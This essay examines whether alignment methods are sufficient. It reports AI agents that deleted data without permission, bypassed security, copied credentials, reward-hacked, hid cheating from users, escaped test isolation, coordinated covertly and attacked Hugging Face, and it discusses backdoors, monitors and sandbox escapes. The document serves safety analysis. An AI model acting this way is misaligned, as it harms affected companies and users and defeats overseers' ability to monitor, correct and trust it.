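Training rewards a model for behaving well in particular situations, and the good behaviour may not carry over to others. For example, in simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented how much work it had done about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5, and concealed uncertainty 10 percent less often. OpenAI also searched these conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none.

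When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, the newer model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking or getting around security controls. In one real case, a user had allowed it to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI reports that such actions remained rare, but the chat results alone would have suggested that the model was better behaved all round.

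OpenAI suspects that persistence is part of the cause. It had trained the model to keep working on difficult tasks, and a model that doesn't give up may try things nobody has allowed.

Training can also reward bad behaviour directly through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score in an unintended way. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original had exploited a flaw in the set-up to copy it. The agent received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI's technical report shows that cheating and probing of the computer environment beyond permitted limits both increased during training that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

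Cooperation may also have spread beyond its intended setting. OpenAI trains agents to work together through an official tool, and believes that some of them generalised from this to cooperating through improvised channels on tasks they were supposed to do alone. Behaviour that was harmless in training may therefore have done damage elsewhere. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but confirming it would take a second training run without the rewards for cooperation.

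Some remedies look promising. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so part of the improvement may not carry over to different failures.

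OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It now rewards them when they recognise that a task is broken and then ask for help or stop, and it teaches them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This addresses the causes more directly, but when OpenAI announced the changes in August, it gave no figures on how well they work.

### Methods that fail together

Developers rarely rely on a single method, but as with the ten protections that Dung and Mai imagined, extra layers add little if they all fail in the same cases. If two layers each fail in a share *p* of cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, then:

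$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Two safety layers that each fail 10 percent of the time fail together 1 percent of the time if their failures are independent, and 10 percent of the time if they fail in exactly the same cases. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises the joint failure rate from 1 to 3.7 percent. Replacing the second layer with an independent one that fails 30 percent of the time would lower the joint rate to 3 percent. This is why Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a method that fails in different circumstances, even if it fails more often.

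The comparison covered seven methods. Two were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and a version in which an AI gives the feedback. Three others were meant to help people supervise more capable systems: two AIs argue before a human judge, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, or people split hard tasks into pieces that weaker AIs can handle. The last two were altering a model's internal representations and building Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.

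Dung and Mai checked these methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses but also differ in notable ways. Their analysis was theoretical, so it can't supply a value for *ρ*. An experiment they cite, by Hubinger and colleagues, comes closer to measuring it. Hubinger's team gave a model a hidden fault that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good answers, and training against attacks all failed to remove the fault, even in combination.

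Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety tests, which they consider promising because these methods work differently from training. But many of these checks depend on a readable chain of thought, including Apollo's counts of evaluation awareness, OpenAI's measurements of metagaming, and OpenAI's detection of some faults in simulated conversations. If models stopped writing down the reasoning that matters, all of these checks would get worse at once.

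AISI found that monitors were much less reliable when they saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions than when they could also read its reasoning, which suggests how much monitoring could suffer without access to that reasoning. In one set of tasks that tempted the model to cheat, it often wrote in its reasoning that its strategy was cheating, then played this down or left it out when reporting to the user.

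OpenAI also tests whether models can control the form of their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words when a user asks them to. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.4 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.3 percent. The rate more than tripled but is still very low, and AISI found no evidence that it undermines monitoring yet.

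Developers can deliberately make their safeguards less alike. To stop models helping with biological weapons, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and separately trains programs to scan its answers, so that the two safeguards are less likely to miss the same request. OpenAI has not published how often both miss the same one.

### How a hacking test became an attack

The July attack began during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company gave agents pieces of vulnerable software to break into. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

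The agents found ways to leave one another messages in a shared internal service and to reach the internet. They then used exposed passwords and previously unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they thought they would find information about the test. Between 11 and 13 July they gained extensive access to its systems and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

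Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and announced its models' role on 21 July.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records, although it set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

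These agents knew they were in a test and wrote about it at length, yet they attacked a real company. When models recognise a test, their behaviour depends on what they think it rewards, so they won't always behave well. This test rewarded successful hacking. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scorer, but they made little effort to deceive people and described their plans openly in their reasoning.

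### What tests had and had not foreseen

On 26 June, less than two weeks before the attack began, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The test estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long people need for the same task. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which made the score almost meaningless.

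OpenAI published its system card on 9 July, a day after its agents had got back onto the internet. Together these tests had found several of the behaviours that made up the attack, but not the attack as a whole:

| What agents did in July | What developers and testers already knew |
|---|---|
| Cheated on tasks they couldn't solve | METR had found a record rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Used other people's credentials | OpenAI had seen GPT-5.6 Sol copy credentials without permission during internal coding work |
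| Reached outside systems when stuck | AISI had set an impossible task, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert |
| Broke into well-protected systems | In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete such attacks by itself |
| Organised hundreds of supposedly isolated agents | No published test measured this, though an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May |

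The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol and a different model led the attack. Most of the tests also covered only one agent at a time. An agent that can't complete an attack alone may still contribute one step to an attack by hundreds of agents, so a single agent's result is weak evidence about the group.

Better tests might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did not act on the signs it had. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI removed some of the flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand at the time that agents were communicating on a large scale.

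OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors of this kind before July but did not run them on these tests. It has since improved them using what it learned from the attack, which gives them an advantage in this case. The claim is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing, but it doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a different kind of attack.

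*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they use their models.

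All of these incidents happened inside the companies, during tests or research. They are poor evidence of how the public versions behave, since those have more safeguards. But a company's own computers are a dangerous place for a model to misbehave, and outsiders can learn little from published tests about the versions that run there.

### A warning that models will seem aligned

In September 2026 an OpenAI researcher published *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which argues that good test results will soon mean very little. Its premises are that training gives models goals nobody intended, and that models often do extreme things to reach them. A model that could overpower humanity would have many new and undesirable ways of reaching its goals. So if such a model realised that people could no longer constrain it, nobody should be confident that it would stay within its intended limits.

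The researcher expects developers to miss this danger because they will keep training models to look aligned, and alignment scores will rise like scores on any other benchmark. Models will read the safety protocols, recognise tests that tempt them to misbehave and explain convincingly why people should trust them. Good behaviour in tests may not count as evidence of alignment for models more capable than today's.

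These premises support caution better than they support the researcher's prediction that such a model would probably destroy humanity. Someone who has no confidence in how a model will behave need not think that the worst outcome is likely. There is good evidence for the first premise, since the July agents did extreme things for a goal that OpenAI never gave them. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in that test, and only about 700 joined the attack. Some agents found the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and left.

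METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. The researcher finds this self-sacrifice especially telling because training had rewarded each agent for its own score. But many of these agents had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their allotted resources, and told some that they had already spoiled their chance of a good score. Nobody intended this cooperation, but it is less strange than if the agents had given up a likely success.

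The argument can seem impossible to refute, because bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour might be faked. METR raised a similar worry in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious faults somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious ones. It said it could become more concerned if future models had far fewer visible faults.

A clean test result can be good news overall even though it makes hidden faults more likely. Suppose someone thinks a new model has a 30 percent chance of being aligned, a 60 percent chance of having faults that tests will reveal, and a 10 percent chance of having faults that it will hide. If the tests find nothing, that rules out the second possibility. The chance of hidden faults then rises from 10 to 25 percent, but the chance that the model is aligned rises from 30 to 75 percent.

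Now suppose that models have become better at hiding their faults, so the chance of visible faults is 10 percent and the chance of hidden ones is 60 percent. The same clean result raises the chance that the model is aligned from 30 to only 33 percent. So the disagreement is about how well models can hide their faults, which people can collect evidence on.

OpenAI used simulated conversations to forecast how often its models would misbehave, and the forecasts were usually close. They should have been far too low if the models behaved well only in tests, so their accuracy counts against the researcher's view for common faults in ordinary conversations. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would act with a real chance to escape human control, because past conversations contain no such situation.

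Researchers can also make a model less aware of tests and see whether it behaves worse, as the researcher's argument predicts. The change to Claude Opus 4.5 had the opposite result. Much stronger evidence would come from an experiment with published figures that changed nothing else about the training.

Researchers could also train a fault into a model on purpose, along with a tendency to hide it in tests, and have auditors look for it without telling them what it is. If auditors kept finding such faults in more and more capable models, the claim that tests can't reveal them would become hard to defend. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves.

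The most direct evidence comes from real opportunities to misbehave, when a model acts as if nobody is watching and people check the records later. The July attack was such an opportunity, and it supports only half of the researcher's case. The agents behaved badly, but they described what they were doing in readable words. If later models get similar opportunities and their records show no sign of bad intentions, the researcher could reply that the models have learned to keep those intentions out of their reasoning. That reply would be weaker if their actions were also harmless, because an agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning but can't break into another company's systems without taking actions that the company might detect.

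## Does the historical comparison hold for AI alignment?

The history of other safety fields may be another reason for caution about good results in alignment. The argument goes as follows:

1. People have often treated a working countermeasure as sufficient too early.
2. Identifiable mechanisms explain why the countermeasure then fell short.
3. Those mechanisms also operate in alignment.
4. So the present success of alignment methods is weak evidence that they are sufficient.

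Someone can accept the conclusion and still think that current methods work, or even that they will be enough, as long as they have a better reason than good results so far.

Good results are weak evidence that a method is sufficient whenever an insufficient method would probably have produced them too, and a single mechanism can make that likely. The argument therefore depends only partly on how often early success lasts. That frequency still matters because it affects how much people should trust a new method before they know the details.

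The claim about mechanisms has the best support. Researchers can watch bacteria become resistant in the laboratory, and some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested. But such mechanisms are better at explaining why a hazard persisted than why people relaxed. Malaria programmes, for example, often lost funding for reasons that had little to do with success.

### How often early success lasts

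Most of the historical cases are well known because something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 countermeasures do well at first and 100 of them later prove insufficient. If historians write about 90 percent of the failures and 5 percent of the successes, readers will find 90 failures and 45 successes, and will conclude that two-thirds of early successes later fail, when the true figure is one-tenth.

Even among the cases chosen here, few clearly meet all four conditions for declaring victory too early. Sri Lanka's malaria programme does, and so do hospitals after penicillin arrived, if Mary Barber was right. American seat belt regulation does not, because regulators kept pushing for more use, and neither does the Surgeon General's famous declaration of victory over infections, which is a myth.

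Malaria is unusual because researchers have compared the countries where success lasted with those where it didn't. Cohen and colleagues counted only resurgences, but *A sticky situation* also covers successes. Malaria came back in most countries that tried and failed to eliminate it, but in only four of the 50 that succeeded.

In the countries that succeeded, the potential for malaria to spread had fallen more than 50-fold since before elimination. If each case used to lead to five others, it would now lead to fewer than 0.1 on average, so most imported cases would infect nobody else. These countries were richer and had less malaria to begin with, but those differences only partly predicted where the disease returned. Elimination may also help keep malaria from returning, because people who have lost their immunity fall ill when they catch it, which presumably brings them to a clinic, and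 health systems get better at treating cases and containing outbreaks.

The lesson for alignment depends on whether current methods are more like eliminating malaria or suppressing it. Dalrymple believes that further training and reflection will tend to improve models' values, which suggests elimination. The comparison looks closer to suppression if, as Leike warns, someone with the means to train Claude could easily produce an evil version.

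Medical researchers have a fairer way to choose cases. Instead of collecting famous failures, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* covers every such trial of a medical practice that the journals published over a set period. It counts a reversal when a trial went against a practice that doctors already used, unless a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, contradicted the trial. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applies a similar method to leading cancer journals. The percentages below are shares of the trials of established practices:

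| Journals | Trials of established practices | Reversals | Reversals confirmed by a systematic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general journals | 1,644 | 396 (24%) | 209 (13%) |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 (13%) | 20 (4%) |

These rates don't carry over to alignment. A reversal usually means that a practice didn't work the way doctors thought it did, while the argument above concerns countermeasures that work but aren't enough. Researchers may also prefer to test practices they already doubt, which would raise the rate of reversals.

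The method does carry over. Researchers could list every countermeasure that halved deaths from some hazard within five years, choosing them without looking at what happened next, and then follow each one for 30 years. They would record whether people cut their efforts and whether the hazard came back. The list would have to include programmes that relaxed without the hazard returning, since histories of disaster leave these out. Nobody seems to have done this across safety fields.

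### The ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer would count as a success in such a study. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, release chlorine that destroys this ozone. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country eventually joined and that required an end to CFC production by 2010. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

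According to official reports, production of CFC-11, one of the main ozone-depleting gases, had been close to zero since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) compared these reports with measurements of the air. They found that after 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell only about half as fast as in the decade before. Annual emissions seemed to have risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the increase.

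Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, but they would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier to explain the measurements. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

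Later work traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* from NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency. The Chinese government cracked down on production (Inside Climate News, *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*), and global emissions fell by 26 percent between 2018 and 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that this prevented any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because people reported the problem and acted in time.

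The concentration of CFC-11 fell throughout, so anyone who checked only whether it was still falling would have missed the problem, which didn't appear in official reports either. The treaty's success lasted partly because researchers kept checking it with a measurement that didn't depend on producers' reports.

Such checks have to continue for a long time. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies continue. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that space debris and emissions of chemicals that factories use to make other products could delay recovery by up to a decade.

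A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributes this to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

The network of ground stations that tracks the ozone layer's recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 governments discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. If governments are letting stations close because they think the ozone layer is safe, they may be starting to declare victory too early, but they may also just be short of money.

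### Two lessons from Chernobyl

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares today's AI models to early nuclear reactors. Engineers had built reactors with dangerous weaknesses and added safety devices to control them. They learned from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 that such devices can fail, and began looking for inherently safe designs.

Aydin and colleagues think developers make the same mistake when they train a model first and align it afterwards. They want to rewrite the original training text so it conveys good values from the start. For example, a model might read *Moby Dick* as the experience of a continuing "I" who is reading the book.

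Kroll and colleagues draw a lesson about organisations from the same accident. Soviet leaders rushed the construction of nuclear plants and played down design flaws. On the night of the accident, a safety test ran hours late because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quotas, and the late shift didn't recognise the danger the delay had created.

Both accounts can be right, because large accidents have many causes. For the same reason, a writer can usually find a cause that supports a proposal they already favoured. A historical comparison is more useful if it identifies a mechanism that people can look for in the new case.

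Aydin and colleagues think alignment training changes models only superficially, because users can easily trick models into ignoring it and even well-meant further training can damage it. However, Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models already understand human values fairly well after learning to predict human writing. If so, alignment training strengthens something models already have, and the comparison with an unsafe reactor is less apt. But models that understand human values may not act on them, and Aydin and colleagues point out that the human writing models learn from contains bad values as well as good ones.

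### Which mechanisms carry over

The mechanisms that depend on people's behaviour carry over most easily. A company can cut its alignment staff after good results, just as Swaziland cut its malaria staff. The damage would take longer to appear, because a trained model doesn't revert to its old behaviour when training stops. But each newly trained model needs its own alignment work, so the cuts would affect later models, which would probably be more capable.

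Risk compensation may be stronger with AI than it was with seat belts. A company can save a lot of money by giving a better-behaved model a riskier job, while a commuter gains only a few minutes by driving faster. People who supervise an automatic system without actively controlling it also tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening, according to research cited by Kroll and colleagues. In 2018 an automated Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, although a safety driver was in the car to prevent such accidents.

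The problem of designing for a known test applies to AI alignment almost unchanged, since developers write training data for behaviours that their own tests measure. The history of antivirus software applies only in part. People who keep rewording harmful requests resemble virus writers, but the model itself would resemble one only if it had goals of its own and tried to hide them. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether models will do that, and the history of antivirus software can't resolve their disagreement.

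Selection for resistance is the least exact comparison. Antibiotics select among many bacteria, while a training algorithm adjusts a single model towards higher scores. But if good behaviour and a convincing imitation of it score equally well, training on that score does not favour the good behaviour. Developers also discard versions that fail their tests, which is closer to how antibiotics select bacteria. OpenAI saw training favour the wrong behaviour when an agent earned a high score by copying the software it was supposed to recreate.

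Unlike doctors, who can't redesign the bacteria in a patient's body, AI developers can change how they score a model, examine its internal activity or start again.

### Quick repairs

The best reason to think that alignment will go better than the older cases is that developers can start again. According to Transformer, many people working on AI in the 2010s thought they might have to solve alignment on the first try. Since then, models have improved gradually, and developers have been able to learn from each one. Researchers also deliberately create faulty models, called model organisms, to test which remedies work. An AI company can quickly replace a faulty model for everyone who uses its service, whereas replacing a failed antibiotic takes years.

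Quick repairs help only if the tests can tell a repaired fault from a hidden one. Suppose a test finds a fault. Each round of retraining has a 60 percent chance of removing the fault, a 10 percent chance of hiding it from the test, and a 30 percent chance of leaving it visible. If developers retrain until the test finds nothing, the chance that the fault is still there is:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.60 + 0.10} \approx 14\%$$

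Faster retraining gets developers to a clean test result sooner, but the chance that a model with a clean result still has a hidden fault stays at 14 percent. Adding a held-out test that catches half of the hidden faults lowers that chance to about 8 percent for models that pass both tests. If developers then train the model to pass the held-out test as well, that test also becomes less informative.

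### When people can no longer check

AI alignment differs from the older cases in two ways that favour the pessimists. First, some models can recognise a test even though nobody designed them to. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests only because people had written software for that purpose. Second, models may become too capable for people to check their work, whereas people could always measure the older hazards with some instrument. For example, measurements of the air revealed CFC-11 production that was missing from official reports.

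Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide their actions.

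Developers hope to extend human supervision by using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Greenblatt says basic versions of such methods have worked better than he expected, although people have put less effort into them than he had hoped. So people may be able to supervise models somewhat more capable than themselves, even if these methods eventually fail.

The damage a failure does before anyone notices it also matters. CFC-11 emissions rose for several years before Montzka and colleagues published their findings, but the ozone layer could withstand the delay because it changes slowly. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on AI failures being survivable too.

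The conclusion that the evidence for alignment methods is weak is less convincing for today's models in ordinary use, because developers can compare test results with what the models actually do. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated conversations were usually close to the models' actual behavior. Nobody can make that comparison yet for much more capable models, and success with today's models is weak evidence that the same methods will be enough for them.

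### Whether safety is ever solved

Kroll and colleagues would object to asking whether a training method is sufficient. They see safety as a property of the whole system, which includes the model, the software around it, and the staff, deadlines and incentives of the organisation that runs it. Accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, so a model's good behaviour is necessary but doesn't make the system safe.

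In one of their examples, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and two fatal crashes followed. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a model's good record in chat as evidence that it will be safe as an agent.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits their view well. Hundreds of agents working together behaved in ways that tests of single agents had not revealed, and staff who saw unusual activity let the test continue. A better-aligned model might have prevented the attack, but an organisation that stopped the test at the first unexplained signal might have prevented it too.

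Kroll and colleagues also describe a practice that has worked in large technology companies. Managers agree in advance how often an online service may fail, and if it fails more often than that, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but they must explain why afterwards. This gives engineers a way to resist pressure to release products, although it depends on leaders committing to the limit before they know what they will have to give up.

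Kroll and colleagues' rejection of catastrophic risk is harder to accept. They dismiss questions about AI as a disaster in itself, or about hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions distract from how present systems cause harm. They also think the people who ask them have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions. These are reasonable complaints about priorities, but they don't show that future systems will be safe.

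Some of their own advice supports thinking about future dangers. They recommend appointing critics to look for the worst case, and asking teams to imagine that a project has failed and work out why. A team that did this for a planned AI system would be considering a hypothetical disaster, and might well conclude that the system could escape its developers' control.

Their claim that people can reduce risk but never eliminate it is true of organisations, since any company can become careless. It is less convincing for individual hazards. Smallpox has been eradicated, and a refrigerator made without CFCs can't leak them. Kroll and colleagues partly agree, because they say the best approach is to design a system so that the hazard doesn't exist.

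Defenders of the comparison could reply that solving one problem often creates another. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too, but reported emissions of one hydrofluorocarbon, HFC-23, still don't match what researchers measure in the air.

If no safety problem is ever solved, it is hard to say when people may stop taking a precaution. That claim also doesn't explain why governments were right to end smallpox vaccination but Sri Lanka was wrong to stop spraying against malaria. The difference was the strength of the evidence that each disease had gone.

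Many alignment researchers take a position between these views and treat alignment as a technical problem that people can solve but haven't. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," Leike told Transformer. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and won't do so without regulation.

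### The cost of trusting too little

People can also make the opposite mistake of continuing to doubt a countermeasure that is good enough. If governments had continued routine smallpox vaccination after 1980, they would have spent money preventing a disease that no longer existed, and the vaccine would occasionally have killed someone. The third brake light was worth having even though the first tests greatly overestimated its effect. If the US regulator had waited for a final estimate, each year of delay would have cost about $450 million in avoidable damage, after subtracting the price of the lamps.

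Distrust of alignment methods could cause similar problems. A developer who rejected RLHF because it can't align a superintelligence would have a model that follows instructions badly and helps more people do harm. Researchers might abandon a method that needed only modest improvements, and hospitals might wait years for a useful tool. Repeated false alarms could also make people less likely to listen to a later warning.

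How sure people need to be depends on what they would give up. Let *p* be the probability that a method is sufficient, *c* the cost of keeping an extra protection, and *L* the harm that the protection would prevent if the method turned out to be insufficient. The protection is worth keeping if:

$$(1-p)L > c$$

If the harm a protection could prevent is 100 times its cost, people should keep it until they are 99 percent sure that they don't need it. If the harm is only twice the cost, they should drop it once they are more than 50 percent sure. Software that reviews an agent's actions is fairly cheap, so even small doubts about training can justify it. Holding back a useful model for a year costs much more, so it requires stronger doubts or a much larger possible harm.

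## Signs that alignment methods are being treated as solutions too soon

People who are deciding whether to keep an extra protection can't wait to find out if they needed it. They can look for signs that developers already trust a method more than the evidence allows. The historical cases suggest eight:

1. Developers apply results from the models they tested to future models.
2. Most of the evidence comes from tests that developers trained their models to pass.
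3. Nobody has measured the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use.
4. Developers offer a record without incidents as proof.
5. They cut monitoring or outside testing after good results.
6. Money and staff leave alternative approaches.
7. Models get wider permissions on the strength of a method.
8. Nobody has said which result would make them withdraw the method.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the reason for a change matters as much as the change itself. In 2026, monitoring and outside access mostly grew, while developers weakened their promises about when they would stop.

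### Claims and the tests behind them

The first tests of the third brake light greatly overestimated its effect in ordinary use. A developer could make a similar mistake by testing one model and assuming the result holds for a more capable one. To check for this, outsiders can compare the models a safety claim covers with those the developer tested.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the Anthropic models in use in summer 2025 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. But according to METR's outside review (2025), much of the analysis also considers "similar future models", and METR (2026) describes the same scope in Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

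Developers update their models often, and one report can reasonably cover several minor updates. This becomes a problem if a "similar" model turns out to be much more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a new analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, though Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Anthropic has also revised its conclusions instead of simply carrying old results forward. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February.

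Carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side of their SUVs did well in the crash test they knew and worse when the same test was run on the passenger side. To spot the same problem in AI, outsiders would need developers to state, for each test, whether they had trained the model on similar scenarios. Anthropic's near-zero rate of agentic misalignment, for example, came after it had trained models on such scenarios. It's normal to train away a fault and then repeat the test that found it, but it becomes a problem if no held-out test follows.

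Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more recent test in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models could cheat. They then put it in simulations based partly on that summer's hacking incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations.

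The incidents were recent, so training on them probably doesn't explain why the public models behaved better. But Anthropic built both the models and the simulations, and "not to the same degree" means the public models may still have misbehaved somewhat.

Developers can also train against a test by accident. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had used the model's chain of thought. A model trained this way may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would make every monitor that reads its reasoning less informative. Anthropic traced the problem to faulty configurations and added technical barriers against it.

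The best evidence about the gap between tests and use comes from measuring the same behaviour in both settings. The ozone treaty shows why both are needed, because only measurements of the air revealed the unreported CFC-11. A model that nobody has used yet can't have a measurement from use, so the lack of one at release isn't a warning sign if the developer publishes a forecast of it and checks that forecast later.

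OpenAI has done this for common faults in ordinary conversations. Much less is known about agents working inside companies. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called the AI tools investigators used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable". If he is right, a company could keep complete records of what its agents did and still struggle to count how often they misbehaved.

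### Challenger and the limits of a clean record

Space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings in the joints between the booster rockets' segments were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. Engineers had found heat damage to O-rings in the main joints after seven of the earlier flights, including the four coldest launches.

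Each time, people at NASA and the rockets' manufacturer examined the damage, judged it acceptable and approved the next flight. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

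Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this pattern. Every flight that survived damage made damage look more normal. Kroll and colleagues add that people in many separate teams knew about the risk, but the organisation failed to put their knowledge together. The night before Challenger's launch, the manufacturer's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

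Even without the damage, 24 successes were weak evidence. If each flight fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no flight in n has failed, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the shuttle's first 24 flights the limit is about 12 percent, so the record could not rule out losing one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. The programme lost two in 135 flights, or 1.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is about 70 percent. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure would have required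 about 300,000 flights without a loss.

The same limit applies when a model never misbehaves in testing. After 1,000 clean runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be 0.3 percent. At that rate, agents that met a million comparable situations a day would misbehave in 3,000 of them.

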